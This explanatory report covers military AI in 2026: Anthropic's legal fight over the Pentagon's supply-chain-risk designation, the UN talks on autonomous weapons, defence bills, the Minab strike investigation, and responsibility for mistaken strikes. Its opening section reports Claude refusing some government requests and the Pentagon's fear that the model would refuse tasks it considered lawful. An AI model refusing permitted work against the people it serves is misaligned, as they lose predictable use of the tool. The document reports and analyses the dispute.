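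Anthropic argued that current AI models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The Pentagon replied that commanders could not be sure Claude would carry out a lawful task when they needed it. According to the court record, Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic had developed Claude Gov, a version that handles more national security work, but kept its two restrictions.

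In February 2026, Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label officials more often apply to firms linked to foreign adversaries, and the department formalised the decision in early March. Contractors then had to certify that they did not use Claude in military work, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*.

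Because the department relied on two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The company won one case and lost the other:

| | San Francisco, August 2026 | Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, by two votes to one |
| Law | Defines a risk mainly as an adversary's sabotage or subversion | Covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology |
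| Result | The designation was unlawful | The designation stands |

Judge Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, and could give no reason to believe the company would sabotage its model. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

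The appeals court did not dispute her conclusions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

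After the ruling, the Pentagon could continue to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, though other federal agencies could still use it. Anthropic said it was considering further review. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) notes that the two decisions rest on different legal grounds, so neither cancels the other.

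Neither court decided whether a language model is safe enough to choose targets. Testers could study that factual question, but the Pentagon's 2024 test manual left out generative AI. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If that is true, the two sides were arguing about a future use, and the Pentagon had time to run the tests before that use began.

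The Pentagon reasonably objects to letting suppliers set the rules. A commander may have several AI products in one system, and if each maker forbids something different, nobody can predict what the system will do. Voters also cannot remove a company's managers. But contract limits can protect civilians while the law sets none, and commanders can plan around an openly stated refusal more easily than around a model that accepts the task and does it badly.

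NSPM-11 aims to prevent such limits. It calls for contracts that ensure no company can block the use of an AI system, disable it or materially change it, and tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. As a side effect, a maker that discovers a dangerous fault could no longer switch the model off itself and would have to persuade the military to do so. The contract should therefore name an officer who can act on the maker's warning within minutes.

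Anthropic's restriction would also have allowed most current uses. It covered fully autonomous weapons, so Claude could still help a system like Maven recommend targets, as long as a person approved each strike.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal.

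Before the November 2026 conference, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but did not settle whether the rules would be binding. A May 2025 version of the group's draft describes the weapons as able to identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. It forbids weapons that nobody could use in line with the law of war. For the others, it calls for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, through measures such as limits on targets, duration and area, and a way to switch the weapon off. "Context-appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate", but engineers can build the listed measures and testers can check them.

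About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal treaty negotiations, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The positions given below for the other three large military powers come from earlier statements and votes and may have changed since.

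| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Opposed binding rules at the 2026 conference |
| Russia | Opposed binding rules at the 2026 conference; has long said that existing law is enough |
| Israel | Opposed binding rules at the 2026 conference; has also argued that existing law is enough |
| China | Called in 2018 for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them very narrowly |
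| India | Has called a binding treaty premature, and voted against a UN resolution on the subject in 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, but that existing law is enough |

China supports a ban, but only on a narrow class of weapons. Its 2018 paper listed several features of these weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they learn and extend their own functions in unexpected ways. A drone that seeks out and attacks people would fall outside that description if someone could switch it off.

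The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ended after four in the morning on the 21st. Russia's objections to the procedural rules had led to some formal sessions being cancelled, according to diplomats cited by the Greek news site InfoCom. The delegates agreed that the expert group should develop an instrument within two years. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports.

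Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity, and noted that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. Both have a point, because the experts may now develop an instrument instead of only listing its possible elements, but the same governments can block the result in 2028. Ukraine, which has as much reason as any country to want autonomous drones, was among the states that supported or were open to a binding protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

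Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Such talks produced strong treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, each within a few years. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither treaty. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it could still influence manufacturers and allies, but it would not bind the forces most likely to field such weapons in large numbers. Even a protocol passed by consensus would bind only the states that accept it. An armed force that wants limits before 2028 will have to adopt them itself.

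### Bills in Congress

American law could change sooner. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, but would also turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", then adds what the systems must have:

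- supervision by a human operator, with a way to intervene or end an attack;
- a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The text would create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to stop AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but this text would not. The Pentagon's test office would check that the systems work against adaptive enemies, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

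Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, both Democrats, wrote most of this language, and the Republican majority accepted it. It also includes parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that aimed to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The requirement for an operator who can intervene goes beyond the directive, which lets the Pentagon approve autonomous weapons that nobody supervises. If Congress keeps the requirement, weapons designed to search for targets alone after losing their communications link would be hard to field lawfully, so the Pentagon has a reason to seek exceptions.

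The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, it includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses across the department. Eight days earlier, a Senate vote to begin debate on that chamber's bill had failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats objected to its overall cost and to military action involving Iran. Both chambers would have to agree on one text before the president could sign it.

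The November elections improved the prospects for the Senate language. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill the old Congress has not passed by then lapses, but Reed could reintroduce his text. President Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto.

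The reporting schemes in the two bills may matter more for civilians than the wording on human judgement. A commander can claim that almost any arrangement is "appropriate", but a register of near misses could show, for example, that the same program has misidentified farm lorries as launchers at five bases.

### Systems that only recommend

Most of these rules apply to weapons that attack without a person's approval. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, including semi-autonomous ones that point out possible targets to an operator. Software that does this falls under the directive when it is part of a drone, but arguably not when it runs on a separate platform such as Maven. The UN experts' draft has a similar gap, because an officer who approves each strike counts as a person intervening in the attack.

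These definitions would have done nothing at Minab. A rule that required a human in the loop would have counted that strike as compliant.

Some rules do apply to decision-support systems. The duty to take feasible precautions covers every attack, whatever software the planners used. The Pentagon's test manual applies to AI-enabled systems generally, except generative AI. The Senate draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so its requirement to keep records of target selection might apply to Maven, depending on how the final text defines a covered system. But none of these provisions specifies how long an officer must have for each target or how many errors reviewers must catch.

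A legislator might have good reason to hesitate before extending the rules. Armies use software for maps, fuel, weather and email, and senior officials cannot review all of it. If the rules cover too much, staff may go back to spreadsheets that nobody tests. A narrower rule could cover only functions whose output identifies a target, places it on a map or ranks it for attack. That would include Maven's recommendations but not its fuel tables.

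A rule on human control should be based on whether the person's approval affects the outcome. Testers could check this before a system is fielded by planting wrong targets for officers to review at wartime speed. If the officers reject 180 of 200 planted targets, the system has a working human check. If they reject only 20, the Pentagon should put the system through the same senior review as a weapon that attacks by itself.

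## Investigating a mistaken strike and assigning responsibility

Some wrong targets will get past every check, and an armed force then has to find the cause before the same problem kills more people. Suppose a software update changes a targeting screen so that when a drone's video link drops, the screen keeps the last picture and still marks it "live". An officer sees a rocket launcher in the picture and approves a strike. But the launcher left four minutes earlier and a minibus has parked in its place, so the missile kills six passengers.

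### From the first report to publication

The commander should suspend the affected function in every unit that uses it. Nobody knows about the frozen picture yet, so the commander may have to stop all approvals from that screen and narrow the suspension later. An air-defence unit under attack may have to keep using a suspect system, with extra people watching it.

Technicians then copy the logs, the software and its settings before anyone installs a fix. Families may report a death months later, after newer versions have replaced the model and the target record, so the system should save this material after every strike. At 10 gigabytes per strike, 13,000 strikes would fill 130 terabytes, or about seven large hard drives.

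Investigators should interview each person separately and ask what they remember before showing them a recording. Some of the Vincennes' crew remembered altitudes that differed from the recorded ones by thousands of feet, and investigators need to know about such differences.

The investigators should also come from outside the unit involved. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes a 2019 strike at Baghuz, Syria, in which the ground unit that ordered the attack also assessed the casualties. An analyst had written in a secure chat, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." When the strike became public two years later, US Central Command counted four civilians among the dead and did not classify another 60 people as civilians. The paper draws on the military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and lists recurring faults, including poor video, incomplete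 strike logs and units that investigate themselves.

To replay the event, engineers run the saved software on the saved data and change one thing at a time. If the new version shows "live" after the link drops and the old version shows "no signal", the update caused the error. A large language model may answer differently each time. If it misreads an order in 3% of runs, a single replay has a 97% chance of missing the error, and engineers need about 100 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

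The force must then look for the same fault elsewhere. It can search the logs for every strike an officer approved while a video link was down, which may uncover deaths that nobody has reported. It should also warn allies who use the software. When a Danish navy Harpoon missile hit Lumsaas, the navy had not heard that an American ship had accidentally launched one a year earlier.

Families should not have to wait for the final report. An official can tell them early what the force knows, correct it later, and explain how to claim compensation. The published version should give the cause, the number of dead and the changes made. It can leave out sensor ranges and the names of junior staff.

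### The records a strike must leave

Investigators can do this work only if the system recorded enough at the time:

| Record | What investigators learn from it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the software, model, settings and any instructions to a language model | Which program to replay |
| Sensor data, with times and positions | What the program received |
| Labels, scores and rejected alternatives | What the program recommended |
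| The target record's history, including warnings and the date of the last observation | How old the evidence was, and who dismissed a warning |
| A copy of each person's screen | What each person could have noticed |
| Every approval, refusal and override, with a name, time and reason | Who decided, and on what basis |
| Commands as sent and as received by the weapon | Whether the order changed on the way |
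| Video and casualty reports from after the strike | Whom the strike harmed |

The copy of the screen is easy to forget. In the invented case, the video server's log would correctly show a lost link, and an investigator without the copy might blame the officer for ignoring the lost link.

These records do not show why a learned model produced a particular label. Engineers can partly find out by covering one part of the saved picture at a time and seeing when the label changes. An office outside the command should keep a copy of everything, because the people who approved a strike may have a reason to get rid of the originals.

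### The unreleased Minab report

The US military quickly began investigating the Minab school strike. On 5 March 2026, Reuters reported that its initial internal investigation had found US forces probably responsible. That month the military assigned a fuller investigation to a general from outside Central Command, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The findings reached Central Command in April, according to CNN reporting in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. An official told CNN that the command then needed to examine mistakes going back years.

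On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that he also called the investigation complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. Satellite images show that walls had separated the school from the base by 2017, which contradicts part of his description. On 24 June President Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us."

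CNN's sources also said that analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, normally review all the available evidence after a notable strike, but that as of early July nobody had ordered them to do so. One source said this review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the agency's assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job. Both explanations come from anonymous officials, and both could be true.

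Central Command let only a few officers see the interviews, although commanders still striking Iran could have used the information. Restricting access can protect witnesses and any later prosecution, but the command could have told other units which check had failed without naming anyone.

On 13 July, more than two dozen senators asked for the findings within a week, along with an unclassified version and a plan to prevent a recurrence. On 8 October, more than 70 Democratic lawmakers sent Hegseth their own questions. In both July and October, the Pentagon said that the investigation was ongoing and that it had no updates. But officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months, according to The Straits Times. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November elections, though the plan was not yet final.

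The House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could avoid this deadline by continuing to call the investigation ongoing, so a fixed date would work better. The Senate's draft would also compel the release of the Minab report and other civilian-harm investigations.

On 10 November the House considered impeaching Hegseth. The resolution cited, among many other things, reported cuts to a civilian-harm office before the school strike, according to The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026). Members voted 211 to 204 to send the resolution to a committee, a step its sponsor said would kill it. Eleven Democrats did not vote, and eight more votes against the motion would have defeated it, according to Prothom Alo's *US House blocks bid to impeach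 Defense Secretary Hegseth*.

The elections have passed, but the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report by early December. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the defence bill's future as uncertain. From January, Democratic committee chairs could subpoena the report.

The military has handled its investigation of another attack from the same week differently. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. In mid-November a general briefed at least three of their families in person, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The families also received a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) notes that the report offers little analysis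 of what the Army should improve, so informing families does not ensure that a force learns anything. But the case shows that the military can brief relatives within nine months. The Minab families do not appear to have had a similar briefing.

Other cases may get even less attention. After US strikes killed five civilians at a wedding in Kuhestak, Iran, on 1 September, Vice President JD Vance said the government would investigate. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* found no sign that it had.

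### What the UN mission concluded

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the Minab strike was an American war crime. It classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack, meaning one not properly directed at a military target.

According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the UN mission found that the United States had relied on inadequately checked intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The building was clearly identifiable as civilian, and the mission found no evidence of military use. It concluded that failing to update the intelligence and confirm the target was more than negligence, because the attackers were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and went ahead.

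Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the building because of an outdated classification, and did not mention the reported commander. Planners could have had both reasons for the strike. The difference matters legally because an attacker has a reason to hurry when the target is a commander who may soon leave, but not when it is a fixed building. The Pentagon's report could show which reason the planners acted on.

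The mission has distinguished recklessness from intent elsewhere. In March it found that Israel had committed the war crime of intentionally attacking a civilian object when it bombed Tehran's Evin prison in 2025, according to Al-Monitor (2026). It did not make that finding about Minab. It reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, although Central Command had said in March that US forces launched no strikes into that city. The same report found that Iran's government had committed crimes against humanity while suppressing protests, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

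The American mission in Geneva did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the findings. US officials had said earlier that their forces follow the law of armed conflict, and Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. Denying intent does not answer the accusation in the findings that the United States was reckless.

The UN mission cannot bring criminal cases. Yeni Şafak's *UN mission finds 'reasonable grounds' for US war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission called for full reparations and for other countries to use universal jurisdiction, which lets their courts try war crimes committed abroad.

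### When a mistake is a crime

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. Under a 1907 Hague convention, it must compensate victims when its forces break the laws of war, even if nobody proves that a particular officer meant harm. But if the attackers took every feasible precaution and still made an honest and reasonable mistake, the state has arguably broken no rule of targeting. States sometimes still pay without accepting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655.

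A criminal conviction requires proof of what one person knew or intended. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a clinic that the records list as a barracks:

| What the officer knew | War crime? |
|---|---|
| The evidence was recent and consistent, and careful checks found nothing wrong | No: an honest and reasonable mistake |
| Nothing, because the officer skipped a routine check | Usually not, though a military can punish negligence |
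| There was a serious risk that the building was civilian, and no good reason to hurry | Disputed: recklessness |
| The building was a clinic in normal use | Yes |

International courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough to convict someone of a war crime. Hathaway and Khan find that several have accepted it and that a growing number of scholars agree. The Yugoslavia tribunal did so in a case about attacks on civilians. The International Criminal Court's statute, however, generally requires that a person mean to cause a result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member of that court. After the Kunduz hospital attack, the US military disciplined 16 people but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime.

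If recklessness is not enough for a conviction, a commander who suspects that a record is wrong is legally safer not checking it. But convicting for recklessness could expose every commander to prosecution, since they all know an attack might go wrong, and soldiers who fear prosecution may hide their errors from investigators. A court can allow for this by convicting only people who took a serious risk without a good reason.

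Large target lists make "serious" hard to define. At Minab, commanders reportedly set aside warnings about old records. Suppose they set aside 400 and 2% of those records described civilian buildings:

```
chance that one flagged target is civilian:               2%
civilian buildings expected among the 400:    400 × 0.02 = 8
chance of at least one:           1 − 0.98⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 99.97%
```

An officer who ignores one warning because a launcher is about to fire takes a 2% risk for a strong reason. Someone who ignores all 400 to save time will almost certainly send missiles at civilian buildings, without knowing which ones. A court that looked only at the strike on the school would consider only a 2% risk. It would make more sense to judge the commander's decision to ignore the whole list. No published account gives the real number of ignored warnings or names the person who dismissed the one for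 Minab. The mission's finding about "the US" is therefore far from enough to support a case against any individual.

In the article's section on reform, which Hathaway wrote without Khan, she argues that more prosecutions will not reduce errors caused by faulty systems. She would put more weight on the state's duty to correct those systems. Her argument applies well to outdated databases, which prosecuting an officer would not correct, but less well to cases where someone deliberately overrides a warning.

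### Does AI leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument for a "responsibility gap" in 2007. He argued that if an autonomous weapon kills civilians, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible, because the programmer cannot foresee everything the weapon will do, the commander does not control its choice of target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Under the law, a commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but a program cannot commit a crime, so the commander may have had no crime to prevent.

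The reply is that people decide to build, buy and use the program, and remain answerable for those decisions. The frozen picture that led to the minibus strike gives a way to test this. Suppose the logs show the following:

| Person | What the logs show | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Manager at the supplier | Testers reported the frozen picture, and the manager described it to the Pentagon as a minor display issue | Concealed a known danger |
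| Procurement official | Accepted the update without repeating the lost-link test that the test plan required | Negligent |
| Commander | Three crews had reported frozen pictures, and the commander kept the screens in use | Possibly reckless |
| Approving officer | The picture's clock had stopped four minutes earlier | Negligent if trained to check the clock |

There is no gap in responsibility here, and how it is divided depends on the facts. If the supplier had clearly warned the official, the official would bear more of the blame. If the crews had never reported anything, the commander might have done nothing wrong.

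Sparrow's argument is more plausible if a learned model labels the minibus a launcher and nobody can find out why. Even then, somebody chose to use the model in that town, and investigators can check whether it was tested on local minibuses. If everyone tested carefully and no reasonable check would have found the fault, nobody deserves blame, just as nobody may deserve blame for a hidden crack in a bomb's fin. The state can still compensate the families and withdraw the model.

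A more common problem is that many people each make a small mistake. The supplier's warning is vague, the official is busy, the commander hears one complaint, and the officer doesn't notice the clock. Six people die, although nobody was reckless. This can happen without AI, but software adds suppliers, data managers and testers to the people involved. MIL-STD-882E partly addresses this by requiring an official to sign for each remaining risk. That official should have the power to refuse, because otherwise the signature only provides someone to blame.

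People who are responsible for a mistaken strike may also face no consequences. In 1992 a US appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by relatives of Flight 655's passengers against the United States and companies that had worked on the Aegis system. American law often protects a supplier that followed the government's specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew about. Palantir says it was not responsible for the data in Maven, and the government, which was mainly responsible for that data, has not published its findings. A contract can help by requiring the supplier to keep the logs, open them to outside investigators, and pay compensation if it hid a fault it knew about.
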